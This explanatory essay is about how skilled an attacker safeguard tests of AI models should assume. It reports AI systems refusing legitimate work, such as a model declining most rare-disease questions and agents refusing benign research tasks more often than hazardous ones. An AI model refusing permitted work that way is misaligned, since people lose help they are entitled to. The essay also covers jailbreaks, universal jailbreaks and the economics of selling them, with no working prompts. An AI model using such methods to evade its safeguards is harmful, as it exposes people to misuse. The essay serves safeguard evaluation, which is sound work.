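# How skilled an attacker to assume for each kind of AI misuse

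## Why one test of safeguards cannot serve every harm

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of an AI system by a person who intends harm or breaks the system's rules of use. Examples include a pupil using an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate and a criminal using a chatbot to write malicious code. Misuse does not include harm that a system causes unasked, such as when it gives a wrong answer that a patient trusts. AI developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, which include training models to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, banning accounts and limiting access. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test these safeguards by playing the attacker. Some tests use a list of plainly worded harmful requests, while in others specialists work on one model for many hours. The results for the same model can differ many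 times over, and which result matters depends on who causes the harm in question.

People who misuse AI vary widely in how hard they try. A casual user asks an ordinary product for something harmful and makes little effort to get around a refusal. A determined attacker keeps trying after refusals and brings tools, money, time or expertise. Many people fall between the two.

### Safeguards on hosted and open-weight models

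A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer handles every request and can add several layers of defence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sorts these safeguards by purpose in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, stop a person who already has access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards stop people who would misuse the model from gaining access. Maintenance safeguards keep the others working as new attacks appear.

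Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, combines these layers. Separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cyberattacks, about biology and chemistry, and about copying the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, is supposed to answer instead. Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days so that its staff can look for attacks spread over many requests. A small group of vetted cyber defenders gets Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted.

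An open-weight model has very little of this protection, because anyone can download its files, run them privately and modify them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that the developer then cannot update the filters, monitor the model's use, cut off a user or shut the system down. Refusal training stays in the files, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that basic techniques remove it cheaply. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's results, put open-weight models at about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The institute assessed this method on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, though not necessarily durable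 once someone trains the model further.

### Jailbreaks, tests and uplift

A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. For example, a chatbot refuses to write a letter threatening a witness, and the user reworks the request until the chatbot writes it. Many jailbreaks work on only one narrow kind of request. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker only has to find it once. Someone with a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons could ask the model a hundred different questions and get answers to nearly all of them. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

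The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that obtain harmful help. The rate means little without a description of the attempts. A naive test uses plain requests or widely known tricks, fixed in advance, as when a tester sends the same 500 harmful questions to every new model. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the safeguards and changes approach based on the responses, as when a specialist spends a week trying to get past one company's filter.

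Neither kind of test measures uplift, which is how much more likely, faster or larger a harm becomes when the attacker has the AI system instead of the next best tool. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it by dividing people's performance on a task with the AI system by their performance without it. If 10 novices in 100 manage a task with a search engine and 30 in 100 manage it with the model, the ratio is 3. If nobody can do the task unaided, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the system has turned a harmless person into a capable one. They complain that attack exercises usually stop once harmful text appears, before anyone examines what a person could do with it.

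A successful jailbreak can therefore give an attacker almost no uplift. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. The researchers had got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company then tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but comparing a model with other available tools is still the right way to check for uplift, and an attack success rate does not include that comparison.

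### One model, two harms

A hypothetical model that handles text and images refuses 98% of plain requests in a naive test, but in an adaptive test, 60% of persistent attempts by experts succeed. Whether it is safe depends on the harm in question.

The first example is fake nude images of classmates, assuming that nearly everyone who wants one is a casual user. If 1,000 pupils each ask once, 980 are refused and 20 get a picture. Most of those refused give up. The 98% describes this situation fairly well, and the 60% hardly matters because few experts at breaking AI safeguards want such images. The model is reasonably safe against this misuse, but 20 pictures still do harm, and the number grows as more pupils ask. Pupils can also improve their odds by asking again. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, five tries give nearly a 10% chance.

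Now suppose the request is for help with a dangerous pathogen. Very few people seriously want this, and the dangerous ones will keep trying after a refusal, so it matters little what a thousand curious students get when they each ask once. If an attacker can match the experts in the test, and each attempt has an independent 60% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 84% after two attempts and 94% after three. One success may be enough, particularly if it yields a universal jailbreak. This evidence does not justify calling the model safe, although it is still unclear whether the answers would bring such a person any closer to a weapon.

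Averaging the two results would make things worse. The model refuses 98% of plain requests and withstands 40% of expert attempts, but the average of 69% doesn't show how well the safeguards work against either the pupils or the would-be poisoner. For each harm, the results need to be weighted according to who causes it.

Safeguards are not equally strong against every request. Davies reported that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. So even a good adaptive test that covers only pathogens provides little evidence of how well a model resists a determined fraudster.

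### False assurance and needless blocking

A tester who assumes too weak an attacker gets false assurance. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, then sent the same prompts again with known jailbreaks applied. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The models had rarely given unsafe responses to plain requests about child sexual exploitation or indiscriminate weapons, but did so more often under attack. The unsafe share rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models but fell for three of the larger ones. This was still naive testing, because Maple and colleagues took their attacks from existing sources, fixed them in advance and allowed one message per attempt, so nobody learned from a refusal.

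Attackers who adapt to the safeguards tend to get further than those who do not. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a repeated pattern in which defences look robust against a fixed set of attacks, then break once the attacker optimises against the system in use. Fable 5's launch tests suggest the same gap. One of Anthropic's partners found that the model complied with none of its single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. An outside bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, so the safeguards were fairly strong, but the partner's result alone would have overstated their strength.

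Assuming too strong an attacker also causes problems. Testers and engineers spend time on rare attackers that they could have spent on more common ones, and the resulting safeguards block legitimate users. Evaluators seldom report this blocking, so it is easy to underestimate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an impractical defence that stops 95% of attacks but also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then among 100,000 requests this defence stops 95 harmful ones and blocks 39,960 legitimate ones, or about 420 for every attack it stops.

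Anthropic diverted most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, and named well-resourced malicious actors as one of its reasons. It knew that this would also catch harmless work, and reported that the classifiers fired in under 5% of sessions. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 99.4% of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused almost none, and Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign in these tests of the weaker model answering instead. These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure, because a block that affects few sessions overall can still stop nearly everything a specialist in metabolic disease wants to ask.

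Computer security has the same difficulty. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which draws on data from a real cyber defence competition, treats successful jailbreaks and wrongful refusals of defenders as opposite failures of one trade-off. That is accurate for a single filter with adjustable strictness, since a stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more defenders. Anthropic describes deliberately setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that a minor jailbreak gets only into this "safety margin" and doesn't reach anything dangerous. Blocking benign requests may well be justified when the harm could kill a great many people, but it is much harder to justify when the likely attacker is a casual user and many people are turned away.

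A system can also refuse legitimate work while allowing hazardous work. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 invented tasks that concealed a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. The test's design partly explains this, since the legitimate tasks were full of alarming vocabulary and the hazardous ones avoided it. But the result does show that a stricter filter is not necessarily better at distinguishing hazardous work from legitimate work.

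### Skill with safeguards and knowledge of the field

The word "expert" in the invented example could mean someone skilled at getting past safeguards or someone who knows the harmful field itself, such as microbiology, explosives or network intrusion. Zhang lists these separately, as two of six attributes in a profile of an attacker, and defines knowledge of the field as expertise a person has independent of what AI can provide.

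A hobbyist who breaks chatbots may get an answer about growing a bacterium and not know whether it is correct. A trained microbiologist with bad intentions may have a plain request refused and not know what to try next. Most adaptive tests measure something close to the hobbyist's skill. When the UK AI Security Institute compared the biological safeguards of two models released six months apart, an expert in attacking AI systems needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one and more than 7 hours for the other. The institute expected a novice to take far longer to develop an attack like the second. It also cautioned that a model's compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

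Skill at bypassing safeguards spreads more easily than laboratory experience, because once somebody publishes a jailbreak, people who could never have found it can copy it. The 10-minute result, for example, relied on a publicly known weakness. Anthropic and other companies are developing a scale for rating jailbreaks, and the draft allows for such copying by scoring how easily someone could obtain a technique separately from how far it takes the user beyond existing tools.

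How much an AI's answer helps an attacker depends largely on how well the attacker already knows the field. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, places each attacker on a ladder below a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible. A novice starts near the bottom, while an expert, an organisation or a state already has many of the rungs, and AI adds some of the missing ones. In one UK AI Security Institute study, people without a scientific background who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A virologist who could already write that protocol would gain much less from the same text, but might gain more from help with a failed experiment.

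The two skills are partly related. Subject-matter experts wrote the hazardous tasks in the test by Wintermute and colleagues, and even the strictest combination of model and software refused only 62% of them. Knowing the field was enough to write requests that the safeguards often let through, so a test run only by jailbreak specialists may understate what a biologist could get.

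## How to describe an attacker, and whom company policies assume

A label such as "novice" leaves out much of what decides whether an attack succeeds. A novice who works at a problem for six months with $20,000 to spend is more dangerous than one who gives up after an evening, and the two require different tests. An attacker profile states the skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time that a tester assumes the attacker has. Zhang's master's capstone at Tsinghua University developed a scheme for writing such profiles. The scheme covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and rates each attacker on six attributes.

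| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Runs and controls own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful field | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Some specific expertise, can plan | Works and solves problems alone | Intuitive mastery |
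| Organisation | One to four people who share all the work | About 4 to 12, with an informal leader | 12 to 30, with defined roles | 30 to 100, with central command | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
| Infrastructure | Public resources | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built facilities | Large, lasting facilities | (no fifth level) |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
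| Time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Someone at level 4 of technical sophistication can train away a model's refusals by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Infrastructure means what the attacker already has, as opposed to money, which covers what they could still buy. A doctoral student who uses a university laboratory is at level 2 for infrastructure because the university can withdraw access, while someone who owns a private laboratory is at level 3.

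The levels combine into 12,500 possible profiles, and Zhang also allows ranges, such as levels 1 to 3 for anyone who would spend a month or less. Separate ratings are useful because many attackers are strong in some respects and weak in others, which a single grade of "moderate" would hide. For example, a small cell of home-grown extremists might have little money or equipment but a good deal of knowledge and patience.

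### The evidence for the money and time levels

For four of the attributes, Zhang adapted existing theories, such as a five-stage model of how people acquire skills. The levels for money and time come from data on past attacks.

The main source on money is Oftedal's 2015 study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nearly all cost less than $50,000, which puts them at the two lowest levels. Zhang added individual cases in 2026 dollars: at most $75 for the 2010 stabbing of a British member of parliament, about $900,000 for the September 11 attacks, and about $69 million for the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Zhang also checked the boundaries between levels against current prices for AI computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment. Very few cases support the top level, and Zhang calls it preliminary.

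Zhang defines the attribute as the capital available to an attacker, but these records show what attackers spent. A group that spent $5,000 may have had $50,000 and no use for the rest. If an AI system gave that group a reason to spend more, such as the chance to buy many more attempts at a task, a test budget based on past spending would be too small.

Zhang used the American Terrorism Study, which covers 1980 to 2016, to estimate how long physical attacks take to plan. Only 272 of its 1,360 cases had usable dates. Of those, about 5% took less than a day to plan, a fifth took ten days or less, and 98% took no more than three years. Zhang gives the interquartile range (the middle half of the cases) as 20 to about 95 days. But the quartile boundaries in the same passage are 20, 95 and 285 days, so the median is 95 days and the middle half runs from 20 to 285. Half of the plots with usable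 dates therefore took more than three months, and a quarter took more than nine.

For cyberattacks, Zhang used dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before anyone detects them. The security firm Mandiant reported a median of 14 days for 2025. About 42% of intrusions lasted a week or less, 20% lasted 8 to 30 days, 27% between a month and six months, and 12% longer.

Zhang acknowledges that the two datasets measure different phases, since the terrorism records cover preparation and the cyber records begin after the break-in. Dwell time also depends on the defender, so an intruder who planned to stay a year but got caught on the third day counts as a three-day case. The data justify separate levels for days and months, but they don't show that hackers are less patient than terrorists.

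### Two profiles and the tests they call for

Zhang's example of a biological attacker is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, uses a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and has pursued the goal for several months. This attacker's ratings, in table order, are 2, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 4. Because the researcher already knows the science, quizzing a model on microbiology would reveal little about how much the model could help. Zhang suggests testing how well the model plans and organises work over many steps, with participants at PhD or postdoctoral level instead of second-year undergraduates.

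The first of those ratings does not fit the description. Zhang describes the researcher as having minimal experience with AI beyond basic consumer products, which is level 1 on the scale. Level 2 means running one's own copy of a model. The error changes which test is appropriate. A level 1 researcher uses a hosted product and faces its filters, its monitoring and the risk of a ban, so the right test is months of patient prompting against that product. At level 2, the same person can download an open-weight model and run it where no company can monitor its use and the only obstacle is the model's refusal training. A developer that used the open-weight test to represent a level 1 researcher would learn nothing about its own filters.

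The example cyber attacker is a criminal group of five with an informal leader, commercially available hacking tools, rented infrastructure and between $50,000 and $1 million. The group knows little about any particular target and works to a time horizon of a week or less. Zhang rates it 3, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 2. A model would help this group mostly by filling gaps in its knowledge, so Zhang would test whether the model speeds up research on a target and lowers the expertise an attack requires. The test would run over several sessions, as the group's work would.

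Two of these ratings also look too high. Zhang rates the group's fluency with AI at level 3 but describes it as intermediate, which is Zhang's name for level 2. Rented infrastructure does not meet the definition of level 3 either, because its owner can withdraw it. Zhang's lowest level already includes computing power that anyone can rent.

The profiles also imply different tests of safeguards. To imitate the researcher, who has time but no money, a tester could use one microbiologist with an ordinary subscription who tries again every day or so for months and whose account can be banned. To imitate the criminals, who have money but little time, a tester would need five people with several accounts, automated tools and a one-week deadline.

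Zhang asks whether an evaluator should count a success in five attempts or in a hundred. In the earlier example of the pupils, each attempt had a 2% chance of success. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in five attempts and about 87% in a hundred. The criminals could automate a hundred attempts in an afternoon, while the researcher, trying once a day, could make that many in about three months unless the developer noticed.

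The other attributes also affect the design. Zhang recommends giving the model hints about what the attacker would already know, so that it does not fail at a step where the attacker needs no help. Participants also need time to get used to the test environment, since a study that ends while they are still learning it will understate what a patient attacker could do.

### Shorter ways of describing attackers

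RAND, an American research organisation, published five levels of operational capacity in 2024 to help developers work out who might steal a model's weights. As Zhang summarises them, the levels are:

1. amateurs
2. professionals who take an opportunity
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions

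RAND's levels combine people, knowledge, equipment, money and time, so they are quick to use but hard to apply to attackers who have a lot of some of these and little of others. A typical level 2 attacker, for example, is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. The five criminals have more people and money than that but less time. The graduate researcher would presumably count as an amateur, because knowledge of microbiology does not help anyone steal a file. That rating is reasonable for RAND's purpose but would be badly misleading in a test of biological misuse.

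STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats, has seven labels for an attacker's sophistication: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. Other labels record the attacker's type, such as criminal or terrorist, and role, such as sponsor or malware author. An analyst might label the five criminals as a criminal group of intermediate sophistication. Other analysts could then search for that label, but it doesn't specify a budget or deadline for a tester to use. Zhang's scale for technical sophistication adapts the STIX labels to skill with AI.

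*Threat Models* (2024), from the AI security company Irregular, is a matrix of attackers' expertise against the kind of help AI gives them. The rows are non-technical people, technical non-experts, niche experts such as cybercrime organisations, cybersecurity experts, nation states, and an AI model acting alone. The columns are greater expertise, greater scale, and tools that third parties create. With greater expertise, a technical non-expert could run an attack from start to finish, a cybercrime organisation could reach well-defended targets, and a state could find entirely new kinds of attack. With greater scale, a cybercrime organisation could send many more tailored phishing messages.

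The five criminals belong in the cybercrime row, so a tester would need to measure both what they could break into that they couldn't before and how many victims they could handle. A test that measured only target difficulty would miss a group that kept attacking easy targets but reached a thousand times as many.

CSIS also considers the harm an attacker is trying to cause. It pictures a ladder below a gate. The height of the gate represents how hard it is for a particular attacker to cause a particular harm, regardless of how bad the harm would be. The rungs include skill, money, materials, authority and a distribution network, and AI cannot supply all of them. For example, a model can write propaganda but cannot supply an audience that trusts the sender.

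In August 2026, researchers who had used AI to design bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria, reported that 16 of the nearly 300 they made and tested worked. CSIS points out that this took expert researchers, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. AI design of this kind may help a well-equipped laboratory, but it is of little use to a novice.

CSIS recommends that testers record the following for each evaluation:

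- the harmful outcome and the threshold for reaching it
- the attacker and the resources that attacker already has
- the bottleneck that AI weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human work and physical limits that remain
- whether the same capability also helps defenders

The CSIS account gives an analogy but no rating scale, so two testers could follow it and still describe the same attacker in incompatible terms. Zhang provides a scale but leaves out the outcome and the bottleneck. A tester would do best to use Zhang's ratings for the attacker and the CSIS list for everything else.

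### Whom developers name in their safety policies

Many leading developers publish safety policies with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Some thresholds mention an attacker. In April 2026, Zhang went through the policies of twelve companies and collected every description of an attacker for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of those policies have since changed, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The table uses the current version of that policy, from July, and the wording Zhang quoted for the other companies. It also gives the date of each text.

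| Company and date of text | Biological and chemical harm | Cyber harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | Someone who is not a subject-matter expert | A moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with undergraduate-level understanding |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree; for novel weapons, a well-resourced team | Nobody |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state attackers |
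| Magic, July 2024 | A malicious non-expert, or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing; a malicious expert |
| Meta, April 2026 | From small cells of low or moderate skill to well-resourced, highly skilled groups | Nobody directly, but a comparison with what expert teams need a month or more to find |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | People with a medium level of skill, such as a STEM education; experts with PhDs | From low-skilled attackers to well-resourced experts |
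| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; experts; terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI, 2024 to 2025 | Nobody | Nobody |

The twelfth company, G42, names an individual with only introductory biology experience and, for both kinds of harm, "a determined actor".

Anthropic has changed the attacker it assumes for its most serious weapons threshold more than once. In March 2025 the threshold referred to moderately resourced state programmes. The version that Zhang quoted referred to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May 2026, and it now describes a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. The threshold covers models that let such a team do without one of the few hundred specialists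 it would otherwise have to recruit. Testing for this with undergraduates or with those specialists would be useless.

The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic covers them in a separate framework for complying with California law, and Zhang found no description of a cyber attacker in that framework.

Zhang's survey quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, but the current version, 3.1 (2026), appeared four days before the survey's cut-off date. According to a newsletter's summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update raises the security standard for misuse risks and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These are stronger attackers than the low to medium resourced ones in the table, who Google DeepMind had thought unlikely to pose much threat of stealing a model.

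Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) had also replaced the text that Zhang used. Its list of dangerous capabilities now refers to an actor who seeks to carry out highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks, without specifying the actor's level of skill.

OpenAI may soon change its wording. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for legal requirements and said that the *Preparedness Framework*, the policy in the table, remained its foundation. By August the company was rewriting that policy because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

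Magic's cyber attacker is the only attacker in the table with a stated education, deadline and budget, so a tester could place this person on three of Zhang's scales. Most of the other labels are too vague for that. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI's biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people have the relevant background, that range runs from a hundred potential attackers to a million.

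The cyber thresholds are similarly vague. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compared its members' thresholds in February 2026 and found that most concern low-skilled attackers. Few address highly skilled and well-resourced groups, though the Forum acknowledges that these may be able to do the greatest harm. Companies also refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift without defining these terms, which the Forum says makes consistent comparison harder. The Forum leaves open whether slightly helping many novices should count as much as helping one group carry out a large attack.

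Anthropic does tie the strength of safeguards to the attackers it describes. For weapons that are not novel, it says developers should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which probably requires safeguards that are hard to jailbreak reliably for long. For novel weapons, it says even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. A week of attempts by one specialist might be relevant evidence for the lower standard but would be much too weak for the higher one. However, these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. For novel weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use.

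Most companies in the table keep their main models closed. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not described the attackers they worry about. These developers cannot monitor or recall a model after release, so they have the most reason to decide beforehand which attackers to protect against.

### Whether results need a stated attacker

Zhang argues that readers need to know the assumed attacker to interpret a result reliably, and need a shared way of describing attackers to compare results from different organisations. Suppose one laboratory recruits undergraduates and finds an uplift ratio of 3, as in the earlier example. Another recruits postdocs, whose success rate rises from 80 in 100 to 88 in 100, a ratio of 1.1. If neither laboratory says who took part, the second laboratory's model looks far safer, even though both may have tested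 the same model.

The argument is right about comparisons between laboratories but too broad as a general rule. Maple and colleagues sent the same fixed prompts to eight models and could compare the responses without describing an attacker, though they could not infer how much harm any real person would do with those models. Describing the attacker is also not enough to make results comparable, because two laboratories could both specify a novice with a month to work, then set different tasks and score them differently.

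Zhang says the scheme would standardise only how attackers are described, in reply to the objection that it would force one threat model on organisations that worry about different attackers. Amazon could still assume a moderately skilled attacker, and Magic an undergraduate with $1 million of computing, but the difference would be easier to see. Zhang also proposes that companies publish their attacker profiles before running evaluations, report how each evaluation reflects them, and let an outside body check. Otherwise, a company could look at its results and then pick an attacker who makes them look good.

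This answers the objection fairly well, but the choice of scales still affects what testers notice. Zhang's scale for technical sophistication measures AI engineering and ranks prompting lowest. A specialist who finds a universal jailbreak by typing into a chatbot would therefore get the same rating as a pupil who asks once and gives up. For a hosted model, the difference between these two attackers may matter more than any other, so a test of safeguards needs a separate rating for skill at getting past them.

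The scheme also describes one attacker at a time and can't record how many there are. It is unclear whether two people would give the same attacker the same ratings. Zhang checked the scheme against published conditions for a good taxonomy, which doesn't test whether raters agree, and three of the twelve ratings in the worked examples fit the definitions poorly. Testers who use the ratings should put a plain description next to them, as Zhang did, so that readers can spot errors in the ratings.

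### Fraud and image abuse

The companies wrote these policies mainly for catastrophes. Anthropic defines catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as threatening humanity's existence or destabilising global systems, and leaves other harms to its usage policy and other research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises that decision.

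The Frontier Model Forum's comparison includes two partial exceptions. Meta had a threshold for widespread economic damage from fraud and scams at scale, and Microsoft's medium level covered low-skilled phishing. Microsoft now also lists harmful manipulation at scale. But Meta's threshold doesn't specify the fraudster's skill, budget or deadline, and none of the attacker descriptions Zhang collected covers someone who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate. Zhang looked only for descriptions related to weapons and cyberattacks, so companies may describe such people elsewhere.

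Zhang's scales would add little for these harms. The pupil would be at the lowest level on all six, as would someone who asks a chatbot once for a scam message or a threatening letter. The pupil is dangerous to that classmate because of having a photograph, a motive and daily contact, and none of the six attributes covers these. To choose a realistic attacker for the more common kinds of misuse, testers have to start from records of who has done it.

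## What attackers' effort costs and earns

How hard an attacker tries depends largely on what the effort costs and earns. People who attack computer users for money usually spend very little on each victim, and research on the economics of security explains why. Much of that reasoning also applies to people who must get past an AI model's safeguards to get harmful help.

### A model of the attacker's profit

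Suppose an attacker has N targets. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a success earns g. Each target costs c, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The attacker also pays a fixed cost F at the start to get past the safeguards, for example by finding a jailbreak or buying one. The expected profit is:

N(pg − c) − F

An attacker who only wants money goes ahead if the gains exceed the costs. Extra effort is worthwhile only if it adds more to the gains than to the costs, so most such attackers put in the least effort that works.

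Now suppose that a jailbreak costs $300. This price is invented, and measured prices vary widely. A user who wants a single result worth $20 to them would lose $280, even if the jailbreak always worked and each request were free, so they give up. A seller with 1,000 customers pays only 30 cents per customer for the same jailbreak. Suppose each customer pays $5 and costs $1 to serve, and the 20% for whom the jailbreak fails get refunds. The seller then makes an average of $3 per customer before paying for the jailbreak. The total profit after paying for it is $2,700, and the seller needs only 100 customers to break even. The user who gave up can now buy the result for $5, so a safeguard that stops casual users may stop them only until somebody starts selling a way around it.

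Raising the fixed cost has less effect on this seller than raising the cost per customer. If better filters raise the price of a jailbreak from $300 to $2,000, the seller still makes $1,000. If the developer instead bans accounts so often that serving each customer costs $4, the average margin falls to zero and the seller loses the $300 however many customers there are. The seller could charge more, but only up to the $20 the result is worth to a buyer. The developer could also block the jailbreak quickly, and a seller who had found only 50 customers by then would lose $150.

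### Why mass attackers spend little on each victim

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks from targeted ones by how their cost grows with the number of targets. Doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost of a scalable attack such as spam, but it doubles the cost of a targeted attack, because the attacker has to do some work for each person. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. At the minimum wage, that would pay for an hour of work on each of 386 targets.

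Targeted attacks succeed more often, but rarely by enough to make up for their higher cost. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails, which trick the reader into giving away passwords or other information, and 72%, or 4.5 times as many, fell for personalised ones. If the spam campaign broke even, each email cost $0.000008, so a 4.5-fold improvement would justify spending at most another $0.000028 per email, which is far too little to research a victim by hand. A targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average and some way to recognise them. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that most people never experience most kinds of attack.

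Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, used the same reasoning to explain why so many careless internet users come to no harm. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. An attack that works in a particular case can therefore still lose money on average. Similarly, a tester who gets past an AI model's safeguards once has shown that the attack is possible, but not that it would be profitable.

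The gain, g, is also smaller than it may appear, because it includes only money the attacker can keep. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, explains that thieves therefore need "money mules", people who receive a stolen transfer and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. A thief with plenty of stolen passwords but few mules would gain little from an AI system that steals more passwords.

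### Why scammers send implausible messages

An attacker's chance of success depends on whom they target. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) examines emails that promise a share of a fortune in return for an advance payment. In one online collection of such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named other West African countries. The story is so well known that most readers recognise the scam immediately.

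Herley argues that an implausible email helps the scammer. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that the scammer must carry on by hand. A person who replies and later becomes suspicious has wasted the scammer's time. An implausible email discourages such people from replying, and those who do reply are more likely to pay. A more convincing email would attract more replies but could earn the scammer less.

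If a successful attack brings a net gain of G and a failed one costs C, attacking everyone is profitable only when the share of people who would pay is above C/(G + C). If 1% would pay, the net gain has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Attackers who cannot meet this condition must pick out likely victims, which becomes harder as victims become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, reducing the share of people worth attacking from 10% to 1% reduces the number the attacker can profitably find by a factor of almost 24.

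A plan that is profitable on average can still ruin an attacker with little money. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, each attempt costs $20, and a success earns far more than the $20,000 cost of 1,000 attempts. Someone who starts with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. Attackers also have to learn the success rate by trial and error, so some will give up on profitable attacks and others will persist with unprofitable ones. The model therefore predicts behaviour better for established criminals than for beginners.

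### Why attackers reuse old methods

Attackers have a reason to keep using a method that already works, because a reliable exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) takes a lot of work to write but very little to keep using. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) models attackers who therefore wait to add a new exploit until enough victims have installed the update that fixes the old flaw. They wait longer if the new exploit takes more work to write, and less if it would earn more per computer or reach computers that the old one cannot.

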